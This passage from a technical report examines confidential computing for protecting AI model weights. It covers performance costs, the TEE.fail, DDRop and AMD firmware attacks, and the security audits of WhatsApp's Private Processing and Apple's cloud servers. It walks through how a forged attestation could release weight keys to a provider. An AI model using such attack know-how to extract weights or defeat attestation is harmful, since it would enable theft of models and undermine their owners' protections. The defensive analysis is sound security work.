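The standard version of SGLang normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one, but in confidential mode the copying makes the GPU wait. Moving the copying to a separate worker, along with other fixes, reduced the performance loss on one GPU to below 1% in most tests.

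Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced the bandwidth available for their joint operations by about 10%, and software cannot remove this overhead. How much this slows the model depends on how often the GPUs exchange data. They exchange a lot while reading the customer's question and less while writing the answer, which explains why requests with short answers slowed down more. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the slowdown and still delivered 94% of the output.

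Wang and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the loss on the H100, so it is unclear how much of the difference from Blackwell comes from the hardware. Better software might have greatly improved the H100 results too.

Starting a server also takes longer. Suppose a developer splits a terabyte of weights evenly across eight GPUs and loads all eight at once, so each receives 125 gigabytes. At the 51.6 gigabytes per second measured without protection, loading would take 2.4 seconds. With protection, the benchmark's speeds were between 3.5 and roughly 10 gigabytes per second, so loading would take 12 to 36 seconds. This delay matters little for a server that runs for days.

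Training lost more performance than serving, about 10% to 13% on eight B200s, and a dense model using a lower-precision number format took 24% longer per step. The benchmark did not test models spread over several servers. Confidential mode stops a GPU from exchanging data directly with the network card, so the data has to pass through the main processor. The slowdown for the very largest models could therefore be well above 3%.

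### How many more GPUs a developer needs

A developer that loses a fraction L of its output needs more machines to serve the same customers. The extra capacity is

L/(1 − L)

For Qwen on the H100, the throughput loss L is 17.5%, so the developer needs about 21% more GPUs. To serve 100,000 tokens a second, it needs 101 unprotected GPUs at 994 tokens a second each, or 122 protected ones at 820. Wang and colleagues call the 21% a drop in throughput, but they divided the difference by the protected rate, so it is the extra capacity needed. They recommend reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

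Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If it used confidential computing for all of it and rented enough extra machines at the same price to keep its output, a 3.6% loss in performance would cost about $47 million a month and a 17.5% loss about $264 million. Anthropic was already short of computers when it signed that agreement, so it might have had more trouble finding the extra machines than paying for them. Both percentages come from much smaller models on other servers, so these estimates only illustrate how much the cost depends on tuning the software.

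### Closed models on customers' own premises

Confidential computing also lets a developer run a closed model on a customer's own servers. A bank or hospital may not want to send its records to a cloud, while the developer doesn't want to hand over its weights. In this case the customer, rather than the cloud provider, owns the machine and might copy the model.

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a design for this situation. The customer receives an encrypted model, and a service called the key broker releases the decryption key only after attestation.

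The developer has to control the broker or at least its rules, because a customer who can change the rules can approve a program that copies the weights. This is difficult at a site with no outside connection, because the broker has to be in the customer's building. The broker also cannot check whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate since the last update.

The customer also controls who enters the server room and can work on the machine for as long as it likes, without the cameras and colleagues that might deter a cloud provider's technician. The physical attacks that NVIDIA excludes are therefore a greater concern here than in most rented data centres, and a developer with hundreds of such customers has to worry about the least trustworthy of them.

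Some companies protect commercial models this way. NVIDIA says that Deepgram, which develops voice AI, works with the security company Fortanix to keep its weights encrypted on customers' premises. It also lists a project by Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, to protect model weights on Blackwell GPUs in Dell's systems for businesses. NVIDIA describes the project only briefly, without saying which models SpaceXAI supplies or how many customers run them. SpaceX, which hosts Claude, therefore has a use for this technology on its own models, but this doesn't show whether Claude has the same protection.

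Fortanix (2026) announced in October that its product lets companies run closed models from leading AI labs on site, even without an outside connection. Its listed supporters include Deepgram and the voice company Eleven Labs, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The announcement is evidence that the product is for sale, but not that a leading lab's model is running at a customer's site.

### Use by leading developers

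The hardware for protecting large models on rented servers is already in use. In March 2026 the cloud company Corvex (2026) said it had completed a production deployment on eight-GPU B200 systems, with encrypted traffic between the GPUs and attestation for the processor and the GPUs. Corvex did not name a developer whose weights it protects. NVIDIA's page on confidential bare metal describes a product for AI labs but does not name a lab that uses it.

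A confidential computing service may also have too little GPU memory for a leading model. The Google Cloud service that Wang and colleagues tested put one H100 in each confidential virtual machine. An H100's 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each, so a model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 such GPUs.

Anthropic has not publicly said that it runs Claude in confidential virtual machines. Eight months after the white paper, Anthropic was still only considering a study of confidential computing for model development. Apple has adopted NVIDIA's confidential computing for its private AI servers in Google's data centres, but mainly to protect users' data.

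Claude also runs on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which NVIDIA's protection doesn't cover. The white paper mentions neither chip, and its only example of an accelerator with its own protection is the H100.

The closest equivalent for Trainium is Amazon's Nitro System, along with the Mantle software on Bedrock. This arrangement resembles the white paper's second method, in which the accelerator belongs to an isolated virtual machine, but only Amazon vouches for it.

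In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a comparable service for TPUs. It runs Gemini models in a protected environment that Google says its own staff cannot see inside. Google owns those models, and the service protects users' data. A developer such as Anthropic needs a different guarantee, that its weights are protected from Google itself.

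## TEE.fail and other attacks by someone who controls the machine

NVIDIA and the companies that make the server's main processor don't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix demonstrated such an attack, called TEE.fail, with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to prove that it is genuine, and then passed off unprotected machines as protected ones.

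### What the researchers extracted

A server keeps its working data in memory modules, which plug into slots near the processor. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded the encrypted traffic between these modules and the processor. They used tweezers and a soldering iron to build an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, and recorded the digital signals with an outdated logic analyser.

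Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues trace that figure to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), which used its equipment to learn which memory addresses a program was accessing.

The TEE.fail team tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors, both with DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. The interposer could monitor only one of the server's many memory channels, so the researchers also had to modify the host's operating system to route the data they wanted through that channel. An attacker therefore needs administrative control of the server as well as physical access to its interior.

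TEE.fail extracted the provisioning certification key from an Intel machine. This key is specific to one processor and certified by Intel. Intel listed the machine's status as "UpToDate", so a tenant checking for missing patches would have found nothing wrong. On an AMD machine, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had recently added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the signals on the wires between the processor and memory.

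### Why the encryption leaks

The encryption on these servers is deterministic. If k is the secret key, a the memory address and p the data, the processor stores

C = E(k, a, p)

Nothing in this formula changes from one write to the next, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext, while writing different data there produces a different one. Someone watching the wires cannot decrypt the data, but can tell whether two values written at the same address are equal.

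Deterministic encryption is harmless for data with a huge number of possible values, but dangerous where a program chooses among a few known values based on a secret. An observer who has seen the ciphertext of each value can recognise which one the program picked. Signing software makes many such choices while using a private key, and Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's key by watching a single signature.

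Model weights are a poor target for this method because the cipher works on blocks of 16 bytes, or eight weights at two bytes each, and an observer could hardly list every possible combination in advance. The keys that protect the weights are much more vulnerable to it.

### How a stolen key releases the weights

A verifier can check that a report has a valid signature, but not where the key was when it signed the report. Intel certifies a key in each processor, and that key is used to certify a second key, which signs the reports. Anyone who has the processor's key can therefore certify their own signing key, put any measurement they like into a report, and send it from any computer, including one without a TEE.

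Suppose a key service releases the key for decrypting a model's weights to any up-to-date Intel machine running version 9 of the developer's model loader. Someone at the provider starts an ordinary server and sends the service a forged report containing version 9's published measurement. The signatures lead back to Intel, the status is current and the measurement matches, so the service encrypts the weights' key with the public key in the report. The provider already stores the encrypted weights, and it can now decrypt them on a machine whose memory its administrators can read. The developer's log shows a normal start.

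Protecting the attestation key would not stop every attack. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its contracts' data inside Intel's SGX enclaves (small protected areas within a program). They took a private key from Secret's enclave and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network, without Intel's attestation key. A model loader also holds a private key, which it uses to receive the key to the model's weights, so the same method might work against it.

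### What broke in NVIDIA's scheme

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no TEE protection. They forged the Intel report and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. One of the programs was a front end for a language model, and its users would have seen apparently valid proof that confidential computing was on.

The attack broke the connection between the processor's report and the GPU's. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere. Software in the processor's TEE normally checks that this is the GPU it is using, but once an attacker has faked that TEE, no trusted software is left to make the check. The researchers do not claim to have taken a key from an NVIDIA chip, decrypted the traffic between processor and GPU, or read a protected GPU's memory.

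The distinction does little to protect a developer's weights. The loader first decrypts them in the main processor's memory, so a thief with a forged report gets them before they reach any GPU. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks use the company's own processor, which the study did not test.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack that some of the same researchers had carried out on older DDR4 memory. At about the same time, a team from KU Leuven and British universities published Battering RAM, which interferes with the memory instead of only observing it. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of WireTap's set-up at about $1,000 and Battering RAM's at under $50.

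The most recent of these attacks is *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026). It uses an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that makes the memory module discard a new value and keep the old one. The price assumes a batch of ten and excludes labour and research, but the team has published the designs.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
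| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Equipment | About $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| What the device does | Records encrypted traffic | Makes two addresses point to the same memory | Records encrypted traffic | Discards new data |
| Access | Inside the server | Inside the server | Inside the server, with control of its software | One brief visit inside, with control of its software |
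| Main result | Intel SGX attestation keys | Reads and changes SGX memory; false attestation on AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys; forged SGX and TDX reports | Reads and changes TDX memory; forged TDX measurements |

DDRop exploits the lack of a property called freshness. The processor can decrypt old data but cannot detect that a newer version should be there. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory in plaintext. They then restored the original data, so the victim kept running and its attestation looked normal.

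They also gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. The processor then signed the false report, so the attacker did not need to steal a key. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

The attack is also harder to notice than TEE.fail, which needed bulky equipment and a slower memory bus. DDRop's board is compact and runs at full speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the team's claim that the board is the first device to interfere actively with DDR5.

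### Attacks through software alone

A provider's administrator can attack without opening the server if host software can exploit a flaw in the processor. Several strong attacks of this kind appeared in 2026, all against AMD's SEV-SNP.

In April researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP relies on a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and a security processor inside the chip fills in this table at startup. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that firmware under the provider's control could stop the security processor's writes from reaching the table, while the chip still reported that protection was on. With this attack, which worked every time, the hypervisor could read and change the memory of any confidential virtual machine and forge its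 attestation.

The researchers confirmed Fabricked on Zen 5 processors, and AMD has listed firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well. The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, about eight months before it became public. A provider that discovered it independently could have used it throughout that time.

In September, *Mior* (2026) described a second attack on the same internal routing. It diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The attack has the same consequences as Fabricked and also needs only software.

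StackWarp, which a German team disclosed in January 2026, lets a malicious host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. An intruder inside the loader's virtual machine could presumably read the weights there. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and had released updates for its main server processors in July and October 2025. The attack depends on hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) also quotes one of the researchers, Ruiyi Zhang, advising operators to turn hyperthreading off temporarily for the most sensitive machines.

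*SKYFALL* instead recovers traces of confidential data that remain in the processor's cache. It relies partly on gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier family of attacks. AMD registered the new flaw as CVE-2026-40671.

### When updating does not help

Processor makers take responsibility for fixing flaws that allow software attacks, and they issue updates. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so a tenant's key service can withhold keys from machines that have not installed the updates. This works only if nobody can forge the version in the report.

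AMD tried to guarantee that with a chain of hashes. Each chip contains a secret root seed, R. Firmware with security version v, a number from 0 to 255, receives a seed made by hashing R repeatedly:

S(v) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(R)

Firmware version 10 receives the root, R, hashed 245 times, and version 9 receives it hashed 246 times. Version 10 can compute version 9's seed by hashing its own seed once more, but version 9 cannot reverse the hash to compute version 10's. An attacker who breaks into old firmware therefore cannot sign as a newer version unless he obtains R.

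Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed R using only software on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They broke into an old version of the security processor's firmware, then used a second flaw to read the seed. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not released yet.

Someone who controls the host can reinstall old firmware, and the seed in the chip stays the same, so installing the latest update does not make a Milan machine's report trustworthy. Shen and Qin told AMD about the first flaw in January 2026 and the second in April, and have published their code. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan. A developer can reasonably set its key service to refuse all Milan machines.

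None of these software results involve Intel's TDX, but that may partly reflect which chips researchers chose to study. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* notes that Intel's technologies have had their own side channels and attestation flaws.

### The manufacturers' position

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the physical attacks work. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replayed data. Intel had published these limits in 2021 and did not plan to register either attack as a vulnerability. It took the same position on DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Both companies have since said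 that DDRop is outside their threat models too.

Their position is consistent, and a careful customer could have read it before buying. But companies commonly sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines. The two claims are compatible only if the tenant is worried about administrators who work through software and not about technicians who can open the server.

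Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a TEE as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. The physical attacks weaken this separation because the company that runs the chip can use them to undo the other company's security. Many users bought a TEE to avoid having to trust their cloud provider, but Chuang and colleagues conclude that users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

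By the industry's own standard, attacking a TEE should not be economically viable. Equipment costing $170,000 might have deterred a thief after ordinary business data, but it now costs $159 plus labour, which is trivial for anyone who wants a leading model. The main obstacles for such an attacker are skill and access.

### Do guards solve the problem?

Defenders of the technology reply that nobody can walk into a large data centre and fit a circuit board to a server. This is mostly true of outsiders, who would have to get past the guards, find the right machine among thousands and also control its software.

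An outsider can, however, buy his own server and extract its attestation key at home, where the data centre's guards can't stop him. If the developer's key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, he then needs only a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to make his request look legitimate, and stolen cloud credentials might give him both.

Guards also hinder a dishonest technician, but less. Technicians routinely replace memory modules, so carrying one looks normal. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop takes minutes to install and that the rest of the attack runs in software. But the technician also needs administrative control of the host. If the provider assigns hardware repair and host administration to different people, he needs an accomplice, and a colleague who watches the repair may notice the extra board.

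The reply fails when the provider itself is the suspect. Its guards would let the team in, its administrators would hand over the host, and its staff would write the repair ticket. As in Habryka's scenario, it could also prepare the machine before assigning it to the developer. De Meulemeester and colleagues add two cases in which the provider's management may be honest. Someone may tamper with the modules during delivery, or the authorities may compel the provider to give them access.

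Habryka claimed that a competent team with exclusive access to a machine could read the weights out of it. TEE.fail and DDRop support this even for machines with confidential computing switched on. They don't show whether any provider would try this, and none of the researchers report taking weights from a commercial data centre.

### Stronger memory protection

Intel's newer Xeon processors offer a partial fix, an optional cryptographic integrity mode that attaches a check value to data in memory. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM, and it stops DDRop from tampering with another tenant's virtual machine. An attacker can still forge the measurement of a virtual machine they launched themselves, which is enough to deceive a key service. The mode probably does not stop TEE.fail's recording either, since recording data does not change it.

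Freshness would stop DDRop, but it adds a lot of overhead on a large server because the processor has to track the current version of every block of memory. A terabyte contains about 16 billion blocks of 64 bytes, too many for a chip to track internally, so the version numbers have to go into the same untrusted memory and need protection of their own. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers gave stronger guarantees, but for at most 512 megabytes. Server TEEs omit those guarantees so that they can protect a terabyte of memory.

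*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a lower-overhead method in which the memory modules help protect the traffic. The processor and the module verify each other at startup and agree on a secret key, which they use to authenticate what they exchange, so an interposer could no longer alter the traffic unnoticed. This requires new modules with their own keys, which someone has to certify. That might be the memory manufacturer, which would then become another root of trust.

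None of this helps servers already in data centres. Intel told the TEE.fail team that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine. For TDX, Intel plans better attestation and protected connections to devices such as accelerators, but has given no dates.

### Tying attestation to a place

Attestation normally shows what a machine is running but not where it is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related weakness that Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and others found. A client can verify a legitimate server and still encrypt its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

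A developer can instead keep a list of the individual processors it rents and refuse all others. Chuang and colleagues suggest this, and some blockchain projects are adopting such lists or similar proof that a machine is in a known cloud. Intel offers certificates that show which company controls a platform. Such a list would stop the outsider who took a key from a server at home.

The list would do much less against the provider, because the machines on it are the provider's own and the provider can take a key from any of them. The provider also usually supplies the evidence of where the machines are. The list becomes more useful if the developer records the processors itself during installation and posts its own guards, as it might when it rents an entire data centre.

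### Revoking keys and detecting tampering

Once a manufacturer learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate, and key services that check for revocation will refuse the machine. But a thief has no reason to reveal the leak, and the processor works as before after the key is copied, so he may have the weights by the time anyone notices. A replacement key for the same processor doesn't help much either, because he can extract that one too.

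Tamper detection would be better if it worked before the key was released. In November 2026 AMD announced chips with a second layer of silicon on the back that senses physical attacks and stops the chip from starting. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* says samples are due in the second half of 2027 and that AMD does not call the chips tamper-proof. They are specialised chips for uses such as defence and networking, not AMD's EPYC server processors. The layer also protects the chip itself, while an interposer sits outside the chip, in the memory slot.

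Servers can have simpler defences, such as seals and switches that set off an alarm when the case is opened. Their value depends on who inspects the seals and receives the alarm. If the provider does, a team acting on its orders can ignore the broken seals and the alarm.

The Pattern Labs and Anthropic white paper describes a simpler arrangement in which only the accelerator decrypts the weights, which would keep them out of the exposed memory modules. But the accelerator would have to prove its identity to the key service without relying on the main processor, and NVIDIA's current design does not allow that.

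## The Trail of Bits audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

A confidential computing service can also leak data without anyone tampering with its chips. In February 2025 the security company Trail of Bits tested a service that Meta was building for WhatsApp on AMD and NVIDIA hardware. It reported eight high-severity problems, five of which a Meta insider could have exploited without attacking the hardware.

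### What the service does

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers cannot read them. But a model that summarises a group chat has to read the messages, and Private Processing sends them to a server in Meta's own infrastructure for this. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that nobody, including Meta, can access the messages there, and that independent researchers can verify this.

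The app connects to a program called the orchestrator, which runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP. The orchestrator passes the messages to a second confidential virtual machine, where a model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU writes the summary. A model on a third machine checks that the summary meets Meta's standards. The app verifies the orchestrator's attestation report before it sends any messages, and the orchestrator verifies the other two machines.

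After each software update, Meta submits the new measurement to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare signs it and adds it to a transparency log, a public record of approved software. The app accepts a machine if its measurement has Cloudflare's signature. Another company, Fastly, relays requests and hides users' internet addresses from Meta, which should prevent Meta from directing a particular person's messages to a compromised machine.

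### What Trail of Bits tested

Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review between 3 and 28 February 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) assumes that the attackers are Meta insiders with physical access to the servers. The team had the source code and access to deployed machines, and started the service's software under hypervisors it had modified to misbehave. This access and testing give stronger evidence than NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro System or a SOC 2 report.

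Trail of Bits reported 28 findings: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. The informational findings posed no immediate risk. The team did not attempt physical attacks or examine Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's monitoring software, or AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware and drivers. It checked Meta's fixes in April and May and completed the report in August.

### Four gaps in the attestation

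Anything a machine loads without hashing it can change the machine's behaviour while the measurement stays the same.

The most direct example involved a disk of settings that the host gave each virtual machine at startup. The measurement did not include this disk. One file on it set environment variables, which are values that programs read when they start. On Linux, one of these variables can make a program load extra code. An engineer with access to the host could have set that variable and put malicious code on the disk, disguised as one of the transparency log's proofs. The virtual machine would have run the code with full rights and still passed attestation. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and restricts the characters they may contain.

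The hypervisor also gave the operating system tables that describe the machine's hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the operating system runs during startup. Trail of Bits wrote a table for a fake device and used it to change the virtual machine's memory at a chosen address without affecting the measurement. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, and included that hash in the measurement.

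A third gap was that the virtual machines turned on NVIDIA's confidential mode but did not check the GPU's attestation. An engineer could have attached a device that imitated a protected H100, recorded the data and passed it on to a real GPU with protection off. On a server holding a secret model, the loader would have sent the weights to the fake device too. The virtual machines now check the GPU's attestation before they start the service.

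The last gap was in the list of approved software. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs that few people monitored and had weak access controls. The app checked Cloudflare's signature but not which log the measurement came from. An engineer could have registered a malicious program in a test log, and the app would have accepted it. The attestation would have been accurate, since the machine would have been running the program in the log. The app now accepts only measurements from a fixed set of trusted logs.

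Three more of the high-severity findings would have made it easier to exploit a processor that someone had already broken into. The app checked the version number supplied by the firmware instead of the one in AMD's certificate, so compromised old firmware could supply a current version number. Servers also reused their attestation reports, so anyone who stole one report and its private key could impersonate the service indefinitely from any computer. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the app in every report.

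The app also accepted any AMD processor, including some whose signing keys researchers had extracted and published online. AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those processors. Meta now records its authorised processors in a public log, but Hess and colleagues considered this only a partial fix, because outsiders cannot confirm that the logged processors are intact.

### What Meta fixed and what it accepted

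Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 findings, partly resolved four and left eight open. It fully resolved six of the eight high-severity findings and partly resolved the other two, which concerned processor identity and reproducible builds. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, a somewhat more favorable assessment than the audit report's.

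The eight open findings were all low-severity or informational, and Meta gave a reason for not fixing each one. One was that encryption does not hide the length of an answer. Meta engineers could train a model to write unusually long summaries of chats containing certain words, then look for long answers in the network traffic. Meta agreed that this was possible but thought it would take a sophisticated attack to learn very little about users it could not identify.

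Meta also did not fix a flaw in how it hashed folders of prompts and model weights. The hash covered the files' contents but not their names, so an engineer could rename the files and make the machine load the wrong one as its model without changing the hash. Meta replied that these files cannot run code. That claim became more plausible after Meta stopped using pickle, a format for weights that can contain programs, but it still depends on the new loading software having no flaw that a malicious file could exploit.

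### What a valid attestation shows without reproducible builds

A valid attestation does not show an outsider what the software on a machine does. Meta planned to publish the finished disk images of its virtual machines, which researchers could hash and take apart. But each image contains a custom version of Linux with programs that Meta compiled itself, and a single changed instruction could be enough to create a back door.

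Hess and colleagues give an example involving the bootloader, which Meta originally compiled by hand and kept in an internal storage folder. The bootloader compares the 32-byte hashes of the files it loads with the expected values. Suppose an engineer replaces it with a version that compares only the first four bytes. It would behave normally in tests, and Meta would publish its measurement in the log with the next legitimate update. To get a malicious startup file past the check, the engineer has to match only 32 bits, which takes on average about

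2³² ≈ 4.3 billion attempts

An ordinary computer can manage this, whereas matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which no computer can.

Meta's design allows for malicious code to get into the system as long as someone is likely to find it eventually. Hess and colleagues believed that in the version they first reviewed, a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's other security engineers would probably never find. Meta has since automated its builds and started tracking where each component comes from. This helps its staff catch a dishonest colleague, but outsiders still cannot rebuild the images and compare the hashes.

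| What Meta publishes | What a valid attestation shows an outsider | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Only the measurement | The machine runs software that Meta registered | Anything in that software |
| The finished image as well | The outsider has a copy of the software in use | A small change in the compiled code |
| The source code and a reproducible build as well | The software matches source code that anyone can read | A flaw that reviewers of the source code miss |

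Researchers also have to trust that the log shows everyone the same history. Cloudflare signed a new version of the log for each period but did not link it to the previous one. If Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could later show a different history to someone who had not kept a copy. Hess and colleagues suggested computing each period's digest from the previous one,

D(n+1) = H(D(n), T(n+1))

where H is a hash function and T is the new entry. Two people with the same latest digest would then know that they had seen the same history. Meta left this unresolved, replying that an attack would need both companies to cooperate and that it planned stronger checks later.

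### NCC Group's audit

Meta hired NCC Group to review the same service, also in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings.

| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks | 115 person-days, or about 23 weeks |
| Method | Code review and tests of running machines | Mostly code review, with some tests in development environments |
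| Result | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 open | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |
| Not examined | Physical attacks; Fastly's, Cloudflare's, AMD's and NVIDIA's software | Those four companies' services and procedures; third-party code |

Heise's *Writing Help* gets 49 vulnerabilities by adding the two reports' totals, but at least four appear in both. Both teams found, for example, that an insider could keep using an old software version after researchers had published a flaw in it. NCC Group counted this among its three most notable findings, while Trail of Bits rated it informational. Meta's fix makes approvals for virtual machine images expire after three weeks.

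NCC Group also found that the hypervisor could give a virtual machine extra network connections through which private data might leave. Trail of Bits did not report this problem, so a third team might well have found more. Both teams reviewed the summarisation feature before launch, but Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* also describes web search.

Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the logs identify the processors. That judgement now looks too optimistic. Researchers published TEE.fail and similar low-cost attacks within about two months, and listing the processors does little to stop their owner from carrying out such attacks. The report is more cautious about Cloudflare and Fastly, pointing out that their contracts are with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the risk to their reputation is ultimately what deters them from helping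 Meta spy on users.

### Applying the findings to model weights

Like the WhatsApp app, the key service for a developer protecting weights uses a list of approved measurements to decide whether to trust a machine. The list and the process for changing it are therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the processor and the loader.

Hess and colleagues recommend that people from two independent teams approve each new measurement. An engineer would take responsibility for the code change, and a security representative would confirm that the measurement came from a logged, automatic build of that code. A developer could apply the same rule to its key service.

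On a rented server, the provider's hypervisor supplies the virtual disks, hardware tables and devices, so a provider insider could use the same gaps that Trail of Bits found at Meta. The developer needs to include these inputs in the measurement or have the loader treat them as hostile. The developer should also test that the loader stops when a check fails. In WhatsApp's system, a program checked the model files against the transparency log, but when Trail of Bits altered a file, the program reported an error and the service started anyway. Meta fixed this flaw too.

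Protecting weights is easier in one respect, because a developer that writes its own loader and runs its own key service only has to convince itself that the software is safe. It can do this with a well-controlled internal build, although the provider may still want to inspect the loader. Meta, by contrast, has to convince WhatsApp's users that software it wrote is safe, so it needs a public log and, ideally, reproducible builds.

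In other respects, protecting model weights is harder than protecting WhatsApp messages. Private Processing doesn't store messages after processing them, so an intruder gets only the messages that pass through while they have access. An intruder on a server holding model weights can take the whole model at once, and finding the malicious code later wouldn't undo the theft. Fastly's relay protects WhatsApp's users by making it difficult to target one person, but every server running a model holds the same weights, so a thief can choose whichever is easiest to attack.

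Outside inspection can also conflict with keeping weights secret. Meta lets contracted reviewers examine its private model files under confidentiality agreements, and Hess and colleagues list a leak by one of these reviewers as a threat. The risk was limited in the version NCC Group reviewed, because the summaries came from Llama 3 8B, whose weights Meta had already published, and only the model that checked the summaries was private.

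## Apple's private AI servers in Google's data centres

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's phones and computers, sends requests that are too demanding for the device to a service called Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Apple introduced PCC in 2024 on servers with its own chips. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it was extending the service to NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. WhatsApp's similar private AI service runs in Meta's own infrastructure.

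Apple doesn't consider ordinary confidential computing sufficient for running its private AI servers in Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the checks Apple added to the rented hardware, including some on Google's software.

Apple had a commercial reason to accept Google's machines. The two companies signed a multi-year agreement in January 2026 and built Apple's newest models together, using the technology behind Google's Gemini. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a defence systems architect, who called the design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". He may be right about Apple's motive, but that doesn't affect whether the controls work.

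### The requirements from 2024

Apple kept its five original requirements for PCC:

- **Stateless computation:** a server uses a person's data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the technology itself has to enforce the privacy promises, so that they don't depend on staff following a policy.
- **No privileged runtime access:** administrators have no special interface that could expose users' data.
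- **Non-targetability:** an attacker cannot single out one person's requests.
- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check the other four.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that Google wants its own private AI service to be stateful rather than stateless, remembering information on the server and making it available across a person's devices.

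Before sending anything to one of Apple's own servers, a user's device checks the server's attestation against a public log of PCC software. Apple designs these servers' chips, writes their operating system and approves their software, so users have to trust Apple at every step. In Google Cloud, Apple still decides which software its devices accept, and the check runs on the user's device, which Google doesn't control. If attestation works, the device will refuse to send data to a server running a program that Google has altered.

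### The rented hardware

The main processor, an Intel chip with TDX, runs the confidential virtual machine, and the model runs on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. NVIDIA promises that "not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. Its technical documentation doesn't support a claim that strong, because NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

Google adds its Titan chip. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) explains that Titan sits between the memory that stores a server's firmware and the components that load it at startup. Google uses the chip to give each machine a cryptographic identity, check that its software is authorised, and stop anyone reinstalling old firmware that Google has revoked.

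Apple and Google also wrote the software that runs on the host, underneath the confidential virtual machine. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes this host stack as built specifically for PCC and open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

### Checking the host software

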